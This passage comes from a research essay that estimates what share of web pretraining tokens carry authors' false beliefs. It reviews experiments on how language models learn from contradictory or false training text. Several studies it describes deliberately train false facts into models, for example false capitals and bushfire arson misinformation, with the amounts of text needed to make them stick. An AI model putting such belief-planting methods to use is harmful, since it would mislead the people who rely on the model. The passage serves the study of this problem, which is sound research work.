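| Tokens of text per fact span | 46 | | Measured, on educational web pages |
| Tokens in a span | 4 | 2 to 5 | Inferred from a few published examples |
| Claim error rate | 4% | 1% to 10% | Partly inferred, partly assumed |
| False claims that their authors believed | 80% | 50% to 95% | Assumed |

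Misplaced boundaries add little to the uncertainty about span length. In the quality check on Wikipedia articles, about 19 of the 790 marked spans were too narrow and 17 were too wide, so these errors nearly cancel out.

Estimating the error rate takes more work, even for Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random. Their system flagged 44 as possible contradictions, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The earlier estimate that about 1.7% of facts are false is based on this figure.

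But that rate is per "atomic fact", the smallest statement that someone could check separately, and atomic facts are more common than fact spans. For a related dataset, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each between 100 and 320 characters long, into 89,300 atomic facts. If the passages averaged 210 characters, or about 52 tokens, there was one atomic fact about every six tokens, compared with one fact span every 12.5 to 16. Many atomic facts are things that hardly anyone gets wrong, such as that a general was a soldier.

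The errors, in contrast, fall mostly on the specifics. Of the 331 contradictions in that dataset, about 70% concerned numbers, dates, places or named entities. If the false facts in Wikipedia follow the same pattern, the error rate per fact span is

1.7% × 0.7 × (12.5 to 16) ÷ 5.9 = 2.5% to 3.2%.

A reasonable working figure for an encyclopedia is therefore 3%, with a range of 1% to 5%.

Web text is probably somewhat less accurate. Local newspapers seem to get 2% to 5% of claims wrong, and the guess for blogs, forums and product pages is 2% to 10%. Quality filters favor knowledge articles over blogs, so an error rate of 4% seems about right for the filtered web, though nobody has checked a random sample of its claims.

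There is even less evidence on how often people who write false claims believe them. Many wrong dates could be typing errors, and some subjects attract a lot of deliberate lies. The only reason for choosing 80% is that most people who write something false presumably think it is true.

Putting the working figures together gives

4/46 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.28%,

or about one token in 360. Hugging Face's FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so at this rate it would contain about 42 billion disagreement tokens. Its pages are less selected than the educational ones in the span count, and their density of facts could be higher or lower.

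The calculation leaves out false claims that contain no specific name, date or quantity, such as the one about reading in dim light. Including them may add few tokens. About 30% of the contradictions in Wikipedia were logical or came from differing definitions or categories, which is 43 for every 100 contradictions over a name, date or quantity. If each of these depends on a single word, while a fact span has four tokens, including them would raise the token count by only 11%. The increase could be larger on the wider web, where popular misconceptions are more common. Searching for contradictions also misses misconceptions that every article repeats.

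### Facts that no author knew

Belief-independent tokens are harder to count, but the kinds of page where recorded output and measurements appear give a generous ceiling.

Structured data and documentation make up 2.7% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by format. Academic writing and question-and-answer forums, which contain tables of results and pasted logs, add another 3.5%. If a tenth of that 3.5% is recorded output, it contributes about 0.35% of the corpus.

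Website software also generates some text. The date and time beside a reader's comment usually come from the server's clock, so they depend on when the comment arrived, not on what time its author thinks it is. Comment sections are 8.3% of the corpus. If each comment had 80 tokens plus an eight-token time stamp, and no cleaning tool removed the stamps, the stamps would make up about 0.75% of all tokens.

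The total is 3.8%. This is probably far too high, though it isn't a strict maximum, because machine output can turn up on any page. It counts labels and units along with the values, and it treats every hand-typed glossary and film database as if nobody knew what was in it. If a third of the tokens in these records are values, and the people who posted them never looked at a fifth of those values, the records contribute 0.2%. If cleaning also removes most of the time stamps, the total might be around 0.3%, which happens to be about the same as the share of disagreement tokens. This figure is much less certain, since every step after the format shares is a guess.

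### Three kinds of text

An estimate for a whole training mix also requires the share of each kind of text in it. Developers often publish less detail than that. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report, attributes about 70% of its corpus to data released by NVIDIA, including web, code, mathematics, legal and instruction collections, but this list doesn't show how many tokens come from each.

The Beam model's mix is more useful here, with 40% web text, 35% code and 24% science and engineering material. We assume that code contains no fact spans, and that the scientific text has as many facts as educational web pages but half the error rate. We count fact tokens as agreement tokens unless they are disagreement tokens. We then add the belief-independent figures, because the tagger marks facts that someone might search for and would skip most machine readings.

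| Share of all tokens | Encyclopedia | Filtered web text | Whole training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement tokens | 24% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Disagreement tokens | 0.6% | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| Range for disagreement tokens | 0.06% to 1.9% | 0.02% to 1.0% | 0.01% to 0.5% |
| Belief-independent tokens | Probably under 1% | Perhaps 0.3%, at most about 4% | Perhaps 0.3%, at most about 5% |

The encyclopedia has the highest share of disagreement tokens, even though its claims are the most reliable, because it has about three times as many factual claims per page as the filtered web. A corpus can have few mistaken statements because it contains few factual claims.

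Code lowers the share of disagreement tokens in the whole mix because it takes the place of web text. In a mix that is about three quarters web text, like Olmo 3's, the share would be about 0.2% instead of 0.14%. The ceiling for belief-independent tokens in the last column assumes that a tenth of scientific text and 2% of code files are recorded output.

For every disagreement token in filtered web text, there are about 30 agreement tokens.

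### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for filtered web text and keeps the others at their working figures.

| Input | Range | Share of disagreement tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claim error rate | 1% to 10% | 0.07% to 0.70% |
| Tokens in a span | 2 to 5 | 0.14% to 0.35% |
| False claims that their authors believed | 50% to 95% | 0.17% to 0.33% |

Varying the error rate across its range changes the estimated share by a factor of ten, while varying either of the other two inputs changes it by a factor of 2.5 at most. If a fact-check of a few thousand randomly chosen web claims narrowed the error rate to between 3% and 5%, the share would be between 0.21% and 0.35% with the other inputs unchanged. Counting facts more precisely would narrow the estimate much less.

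The estimate also depends on the definition of a fact. When Feldman and colleagues applied the stricter definition used by Zhao and colleagues to Wikipedia, they found about 40% fewer facts. If the stricter definition had the same effect on web pages, the working estimate would fall from 0.28% to 0.17%. Neither figure is the true one, because they count different things.

The estimate for filtered web text reaches its limits of 0.02% and 1.0% only if all three inputs are at their lowest or all at their highest, which is unlikely. If the inputs vary independently, and each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the right figure, the combined 90% range is roughly 0.04% to 0.5%, or 6 to 80 billion tokens out of 15 trillion. The 0.28% figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

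### Counting bits instead of tokens

Since training minimizes loss, the share in bits may matter more than the share in tokens.

In the bridge example, suppose there are fifty equally plausible opening years, and 4% of historians get the year wrong, picking one of the other 49 at random. A predictor with no information about the bridge has an average loss of 5.64 bits on the year. Giving it the true year reduces the loss to 0.47 bits, and also giving it each historian's belief removes the rest. Adding the beliefs to the truth therefore removes 8% of the original loss, although only 4% of the claims are wrong. This share would be 2.4% with an error rate of 1%, and 18% with an error rate of 10%.

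Mistakes also cause most of the loss that remains once a model knows the facts. A model that correctly gives the true year a probability of 96% loses 0.06 bits when a historian is right and 10.3 bits when one is wrong, so wrong claims cause 88% of its loss on such years.

If a good model loses an average of 2 bits per token, the 46 tokens for each fact span add up to 92 bits of loss. Belief accounts for 0.47 of those bits, or a little under 0.4 after removing slips and lies, which is about 0.4% of the total loss. Disagreement tokens make up 0.28% of all tokens, so measuring in bits instead of tokens raises the share by about half. For facts that a model cannot recall or work out, a wrong year adds no more loss than a right one, and the share of the loss would be only about 0.2%.

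Real mistakes are often easier to predict than random ones. Among the numerical contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, 42% were off by one, and many of these involved years. A model could therefore give the two years next to the true one 42% of the probability it assigns to errors. Its loss on an off-by-one mistake would then be 6.9 bits instead of 10.3.

Near misses also affect the token count. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and an author writes 1872 instead of 1871, the true and mistaken years share their first three tokens. All four count as disagreement tokens because the author's belief about the year is false, but a model that predicts the true year is penalized only on the last one. If one token in each mistaken span differed in this way, the share of tokens where truth and belief lead to different predictions would be 0.07%.

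Belief-independent tokens can account for a much larger share of the loss than of the tokens, but some of that loss comes from hashes, from which a model learns nothing. A common type of hash is 64 characters long and contains 256 bits, the same as 128 ordinary tokens at 2 bits each. A temperature reading is more useful, because a model can predict it from the season, the place and the previous reading.

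### Errors that cluster

One could object that a single share describes hardly any actual text. In Semnani and colleagues' sample, history articles had the highest rate of contradictions, at 17.7%, followed by everyday life and by society and the social sciences. Technology had 9.4% and mathematics 5.6%. All these rates are well above the overall 3.3%, so they were probably calculated on a different base, and only their order is informative. Still, history seems clearly less consistent than mathematics.

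On the web the differences could be much larger. Suppose 5% of fact spans are about subjects such as miracle cures, where 30% of claims are false, and the other 95% have an error rate of 2.6%. The average error rate is still 4%. But disagreement tokens would make up 2.1% of the text about the first group and only 0.18% of the rest, assuming both have the same density of facts.

This makes the average a poor guide to what a model would gain by learning to recognize mistaken authors, though it doesn't make the total wrong. An audit should therefore report error rates by subject and sample extra claims from the subjects with the most errors.

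### Shares and totals

The number of disagreement tokens may also be more useful to know than their share. At four tokens per claim, 42 billion tokens come to about 10 billion mistaken claims. Training corpora have also grown since FineWeb. Willison (2026) describes Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, as trained on 45 trillion tokens. Those include images, audio and video, but if a third of them were similar web text, that third would contain as many mistaken claims as FineWeb.

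Whether 10 billion is a lot depends on how often the same mistake recurs. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts that researchers deliberately train into models, finds that a model typically adopts one after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at an average of about 500 tokens per document. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 40 false facts. Its rate of belief in them was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so the last 400 documents made little difference.

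The two studies measure belief differently, and both use documents written to promote a false claim, whereas a web page usually mentions a fact in passing. In both studies, though, repetition matters. If 2,000 statements were enough to teach an error, 10 billion mistaken claims could in principle teach five million different errors. If only 1% of those claims repeated errors found on many pages, the maximum would be about 50,000 errors. The other 99% would be mistakes that appear once or twice, such as a wrong birthplace or opening year.

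The objection is partly right, because a model may need a certain number of examples to learn a pattern at all, and doubling a corpus doubles the number of examples without changing the share. The share is more useful for judging how much a model would lower its loss by learning that pattern instead of something else, such as grammar or code. Neither the number nor the share measures how many of the mistakes are the same.

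### Claims with no settled answer

The calculation assumes that every fact span is true or false, but many are neither, or nobody can find out which they are. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, along with a check of 20,092 of its claims. The share of true claims fell from 94% for the subjects closest to the starting point to 56% for the most distant and obscure ones. The share of false claims stayed below 2%, while the share that the checkers couldn't verify rose from at most 6% to at least 42%.

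The results in *LLMPEDIA* don't support its conclusion that the model was not making more false statements about obscure subjects. If a quarter of the unverifiable claims were false, the error rate for those subjects would be above 10%. Any audit of the web has the same problem, because obscure facts are common there and evidence about them is scarce.

More evidence doesn't always help, because sources disagree. Semnani and colleagues also examined FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing automatic fact-checkers against Wikipedia, and found that 7.3% of the claims it labels as supported conflict with something else in Wikipedia. The verdict on those claims depends on which article the checker reads, and their share is larger than the 4% error rate an audit would be trying to measure. About 13% of the contradictions they collected in Wikipedia itself came from differing definitions or categories, where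 both statements may be defensible.

Claims that nobody can check are still true or false, so they belong in the calculation and widen its range. Tokens in claims with no fact of the matter fit none of the three kinds, because the author's belief is neither true nor false. For example, two historians might date the end of an empire to different years because they define "empire" differently. A model could predict the year each one writes from that historian's belief, but not from the facts about the empire alone.

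Tokens in claims with no settled answer could easily outnumber disagreement tokens. If a tenth of the fact spans in filtered web text had no settled answer, they would account for 0.87% of all tokens, three times the working figure for mistaken beliefs. A model would need to track what authors think to predict these tokens well, even if every author were perfectly informed.

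## What models learn from mixed true and false text

If about 0.28% of the tokens in filtered web text follow an author's mistaken belief, a model could ignore all of them and lose very little. Whether it does also depends on how common the false answer is on each question. The working error rate of 4% is an average over all questions, including some where the false answer never appears in the corpus and others where it is more common than the true one.

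Researchers have trained models on text in which they control how many claims are false and in what way. Most use far more false text than the web seems to contain, often half the corpus, which makes effects easier to measure. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of which kinds of error a model learns than of how much a realistic amount of false text affects it.

### Contradictory solutions to the same problem

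Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one (*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, 2026). In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain unrelated errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c, produces every error in problems of the same type. Correct and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike, so frequency alone would not lead a model to favor either.

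The usual test of whether a model favors the truth compares the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution. A model with no preference for the truth can pass this test easily by reproducing the frequencies in its training text. Suppose half the solutions in the corpus are correct, and a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions. If the model can't predict which wrong solution the corpus contains, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%.

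Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution)

A model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many different errors are possible. The table shows the results, averaged over four training runs at each size.

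| Parameters | Correct solution wins the usual test, scattered errors | Share, scattered errors | Share, one false rule | Share, one false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors in the training text are scattered, the largest model gives the correct solution a 59.0% share, nine points more than its frequency justifies. The usual test makes this preference look about four times as large. The smaller models are also bad at mathematics, so their low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. Even when trained on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, the 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct one only 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%.

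A second corpus, in which the right and wrong solutions belong to different problems, gave almost the same result at 86 million parameters (59.4%). With this corpus, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

Models may prefer correct solutions because they can learn the correct method once and use it on every problem, but have to memorize scattered errors one by one. Training does little to remove this preference, because when correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, splitting the probability 59 to 41 instead of evenly raises the loss by only about 0.02 bits per solution.

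Another possible explanation is that the model gives some probability to strings that aren't on the list. If it gave 50% to the correct solution, 40% to the listed errors and 10% to other strings, the correct solution's share would be 50/90, or 56%, without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov acknowledges that the tests on error-free text do not exclude a bias in models trained on contradictions.

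The correct solution's share was higher than its frequency even when errors outnumbered it. With four scattered errors for every correct solution, matching the frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%, or 31% on problems where all the solutions had the same length.

### One false rule

The models showed no preference for the truth when the errors all followed one false rule. The shares in the table are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. On problems where both solutions have the same length, the shares are close to 50%.

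The models follow the false rule when it is more common than the true one. At 3.5 million parameters, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the texts followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The usual test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. In half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, a program replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. When new paragraphs were paired with altered versions, the models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Replacing each name at random raised this to about 70%, but that figure is hard to interpret. Random replacement can produce so many different false paragraphs that even a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every pair.

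This fits the arithmetic for Canberra and Sydney, in which a model assigns a shared error about as much probability as its frequency justifies, with no penalty for being false.

The one exception was a separate experiment in which the false rule added a fixed amount to the result of the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though only one wrong solution was possible and the two solutions were the same length. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the false rule did worse because it conflicted with correct arithmetic in the rest of the text.

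When the problems included checks that tied the false rule to other kinds of mathematics, the 3.5-million-parameter models preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without the checks. These figures come only from the pairwise test, which may exaggerate the effect. The result is relevant to web text because a widespread error there usually conflicts with something else that people write. For example, the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital conflicts with pages that place Parliament in Canberra.

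### Errors that a model can predict

Some errors vary with the question but follow a consistent rule. A child who forgets to carry the one gives different wrong answers to different sums, but anyone who knows the habit can predict them.

Krestnikov tested errors of this kind with larger models, which had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong multiplication result was the true product plus one of ten amounts from a table. In one corpus, the last digit of one of the numbers determined the amount, so a model could learn the pattern. In another, the error was random. For both of these corpora, the share covered the same set of about 17 possible errors. In a third, one false rule produced every error, so each problem had only one possible wrong solution. Krestnikov tested all the models on new problems.

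| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Errors that follow a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

When a digit determined the error, the correct solution fell below 50%. It was still about twice as probable as the error the rule selected (65% to 35% at 474 million parameters), so the models did not favor the false system outright. Their predictions of the correct product may just have become less certain. Still, how little a model learns from errors seems to depend more on their being unpredictable than on their being false, and the near misses and popular misconceptions on the web are both fairly predictable.

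### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper made a stronger argument, based on compression. It held that a model gives more probability to whichever system of answers takes fewer bits to store, so the more complicated a false system is, the less probability the model should give it relative to the true one.

Two experiments seemed to support this. In one, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two and chose between them at random for each problem. The correct solution won 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but the full share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had only divided the same probability between two wrong solutions, which made each easier to beat. In the other, a single false rule used between 1 and 64 stored numbers, and the full share didn't rise as more were used.

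The current version therefore withdraws the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the errors, that it appears at every model size, and that models prefer a consistent false rule to the truth. That last result was an effect of length. Compression may still explain the difference between scattered and consistent errors, but the experiments do not measure it.

The remaining results are narrow in scope, and nearly all of them concern school mathematics, where a program can list every possible error. An older model design with 413 million parameters showed almost no preference for the truth (51.2%), so the effect may depend on the design. The models of up to 86 million parameters each trained on about 41 million characters, far less text than the more than 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4.

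### Many different mistakes and one right answer

Even a model that only matches frequencies can give more accurate answers than the people who wrote its training text. *Transcendence* (2024) showed this with chess. A model trained on games by players below a certain rating played better than any of them. The players made different mistakes, so the model's most probable move was in effect the one they would have voted for. Later work has extended the result to facts.

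In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. A small model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

The model was right more often than a single expert only when it always gave its most probable answer. When it chose answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right about as often as a single expert. It had learned how often each answer appeared, and the right answer was the most common because the wrong ones were all different.

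The result is therefore compatible with the much smaller preference in the mathematics experiments. Abreu and colleagues counted how often the top answer was right, while Krestnikov measured how far the probability given to the truth exceeded its frequency. Krestnikov also had the 86-million-parameter models write their most probable solutions. Those trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%.

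Scattered errors do little harm to a model's answers on subjects that many people write about, because correct statements outnumber them. This majority effect can't help with a fact that appears in only one text, such as the year a minor bridge opened, and it makes answers worse when most authors share the same misconception.

A model may still get the right answer to a question that most people get wrong, if the people who know more about it also write more about it. Abreu and colleagues express this as a condition for two authors, *a* and *b*. The model can beat both of them only if, averaged over the test questions,

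(skill of *a* − skill of *b*) × (frequency of *a* − frequency of *b*) > 0,

where frequency means how likely each author is to have written the text on that question. In their experiments, models did well even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Local historians probably meet this condition. It is more doubtful for miracle cures, which doctors have little reason to write about and sellers have every reason to.

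*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found a link between frequency and recall, in an ordinary pretraining corpus. It compared saved versions of a model from six points in its training. The more often a fact appeared in the corpus, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly. This relationship emerged early and became stronger with training. The study tested only true facts, so it doesn't show whether a false claim needs more repetitions than a true one.

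### Learning both what is true and what people think

The models discussed so far had no clues about who was writing. Text on the web usually comes with some, and a model can use them to predict a true statement from one author and a false one from another.

Joshi and colleagues, who proposed that models group authors as truthful or untruthful, tested whether a model can switch between the two groups. They gave the chatbot Alpaca further training on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, then asked it unrelated questions from the same set. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not produce the improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain it. The model can't have learned the facts from a few hundred answers about other subjects, so it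 must have learned many of them earlier.

However, part of the gain may come from the test, since "no" is the right answer to many TruthfulQA questions. On another set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

They also built an arithmetic dataset in which every operator has a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation begins with a label for its author. When some authors were reliably truthful and others reliably untruthful, a small model trained on the equations correctly predicted how an author would use an operator it had never seen them use. It could not do this when each author was truthful about different operators.

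Just before the model answered, probes of its activations could recover both the true and the false result, whoever the author was. For the most truthful author, they recovered the true result 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. The model had apparently computed both and then selected one. But "true" was only a name for one of the two meanings, and nothing outside the text made it correct. The model learned two systems of belief and which authors held each, much as Andreas's network did with the imagined encyclopedia.

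These experiments date from 2023, and Alpaca is far weaker than current chatbots. The most important later work is *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, in which Ravfogel and colleagues removed the author labels. They used a simplified world of paired statements, where the only clue to the second statement is whether the first was right. "True" again means only the most common answer.

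The model learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 training steps, it had memorized the correct answers, and it gave them with near certainty even after a false first statement. Its activations began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, it became less confident in the correct answer when the first statement was false.

When the model reads a statement, it combines the answer it has memorized with the answer in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, leaving a much smaller signal than if they differ. The model then rescales its activations to a standard size. When the signal is small, this rescaling magnifies everything else, including the prediction for the second statement, which is why that prediction is sharper after a true statement than after a false one.

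Little false text was needed for the separation to appear, which is the result that matters most here. In the main experiment, 1% of the examples were false, so the model had seen about 10,000 false examples out of a million when the separation appeared. It also appeared, more slowly, when 0.1% were false, although detecting them could then save the model at most about 0.01 bits per example. It did not appear when no examples were false. A claim error rate of 4% is well above the rates at which the separation appeared in these experiments.

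The comparison makes web text look better for learning truth than it is. The model world contains only factual claims, and a false claim there is always followed by another false one. On a web page, a false claim is often surrounded by true ones, and most tokens have nothing to do with facts, so a language model may have better ways to lower its loss than tracking which claims are true.

Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results with short English statements about real people and places, though each model saw only one type of fact, such as where people worked. They also tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model from 2024. After two false statements about which languages people speak, it assigned less than a quarter as much probability to the right answer for the next statement as it did after two true ones. When they shifted its activations in the direction that separates true from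 false, the probability of the right answer tended to rise. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Llama learned the distinction in the way the small models did.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model could learn more from some sources than from others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* by inventing 1,000 people and giving each two conflicting biographies in different styles. They trained Llama 2 7B on both and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

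| Styles compared | Share of facts where the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching their style. Within one family of models, the larger ones preferred newspapers to social media more strongly.

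Li and colleagues then showed that this preference comes from agreement between texts. They attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and made one group agree with most of the other texts. The model then favored that group's version of facts that no other text mentioned. The preference for real newspapers over novels disappeared when both agreed with other texts equally often, and it reversed when novels agreed nine times as often.

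So a model can learn which kinds of sources are reliable from claims that many texts confirm, then apply this to claims that appear only once, where voting fails. This helps the model learn the truth if formal sources are also more accurate about rare facts. It does not help with errors in the formal sources themselves, such as the uncorrected figures in EU law.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied trust using texts whose style gave no clue to their reliability. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them. Other texts each gave an identity for an alias and began with one of two random strings. The identity was always consistent with the answers after one string and never after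 the other.

The second stage trained the model on identifications of new aliases, each preceded by one of the same two strings, without any questions. When later asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the identifications that followed the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 training runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text.

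When the strings were a good guide only 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on whether an identification was consistent with the answers. It learned the reliable source's mistakes more readily than the unreliable source's correct statements. A trusted source that is occasionally wrong could therefore spread its errors especially well.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It shrank when each training step covered more text, and nearly disappeared when each step covered the whole dataset, although the model also learned less overall. It remains unexplained why, on some questions, the model learned more from identifications that included a string it had never seen than from those that included the reliable string.

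These two studies used models that are now several generations old. Later work is closer to real pretraining, but it mostly measures how fast a model learns, not whether its answers follow the right source. A result from *Physics of Language Models* (2024) links the two. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, a model stored much less knowledge from the useful eighth. Putting a special token before the useful text, much as a web address might precede a page, recovered much of the loss. However, the junk was useless facts about other things and didn't contradict the useful ones.

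*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned more from the same amount of text when each document began with its real web address. The paper suggests that models may learn to prioritize useful sources, but also that the addresses may just help them organize the text. Labels describing a document's topic worked about as well as its address, which favors the second explanation.

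The follow-up studies disagree about whether quality scores help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw web addresses during training needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, while quality scores made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores saved as much training as addresses did, but coarse scores did not help. The earlier study may therefore have used too few grades. Both studies tested general ability, so neither shows that a model learned to distrust false pages.

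Trained models also weigh the sources in a prompt inconsistently. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that every model it tested preferred information with a named source to information without one. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), however, no model consistently chose the trustworthy source when two contradicted each other. Llama models tended to follow the first source, and GPT-4o often followed the last. Both studies tested sources given in a prompt, and a model might still weigh sources better when it learns from them in training.

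### False text in realistic amounts

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a newer model and a share of false text much closer to the estimate for the web. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

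They continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages based on these posts. If each passage contained one mistaken four-token fact span, about 0.16% of the tokens would be disagreement tokens, compared with the working estimate of 0.28% for filtered web text.

This was enough to change what the model wrote. In 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, it said that people had been arrested for arson. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The effect varied a lot between the three training runs on the uncorrected posts, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

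The models often retained the story about arson but not the false number. Describing the cases as arrests was enough to teach the models the false claim, even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. Counting fact spans would miss this kind of error because the error depends on an ordinary word.

Like the vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues planted, the false text all repeated a single story, so the result doesn't show what the same amount of false text would do if its errors were scattered.

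In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements of each of several false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly for the capital, the models then favored the false one at least 95.8% of the time. But when a simple program used their answers to yes-or-no questions to pick the capital from eight cities, it picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The training had taught the models to complete the false sentence but left most of their information about the real capital intact. Developers may also see the reverse, where a model answers a direct question correctly but still makes mistakes that come from false training text.

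None of these experiments approaches the scale of a current model's pretraining. The largest model trained from scratch on controlled errors in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters, and the studies with larger models added false text after ordinary pretraining. It is also unclear how greater size would change the results. Larger models are better at recognizing authors, and the preferences for formal text and reliable sources both grew with size. But a larger model can memorize more of the scattered errors, which would bring its probabilities back towards the frequencies in the text.
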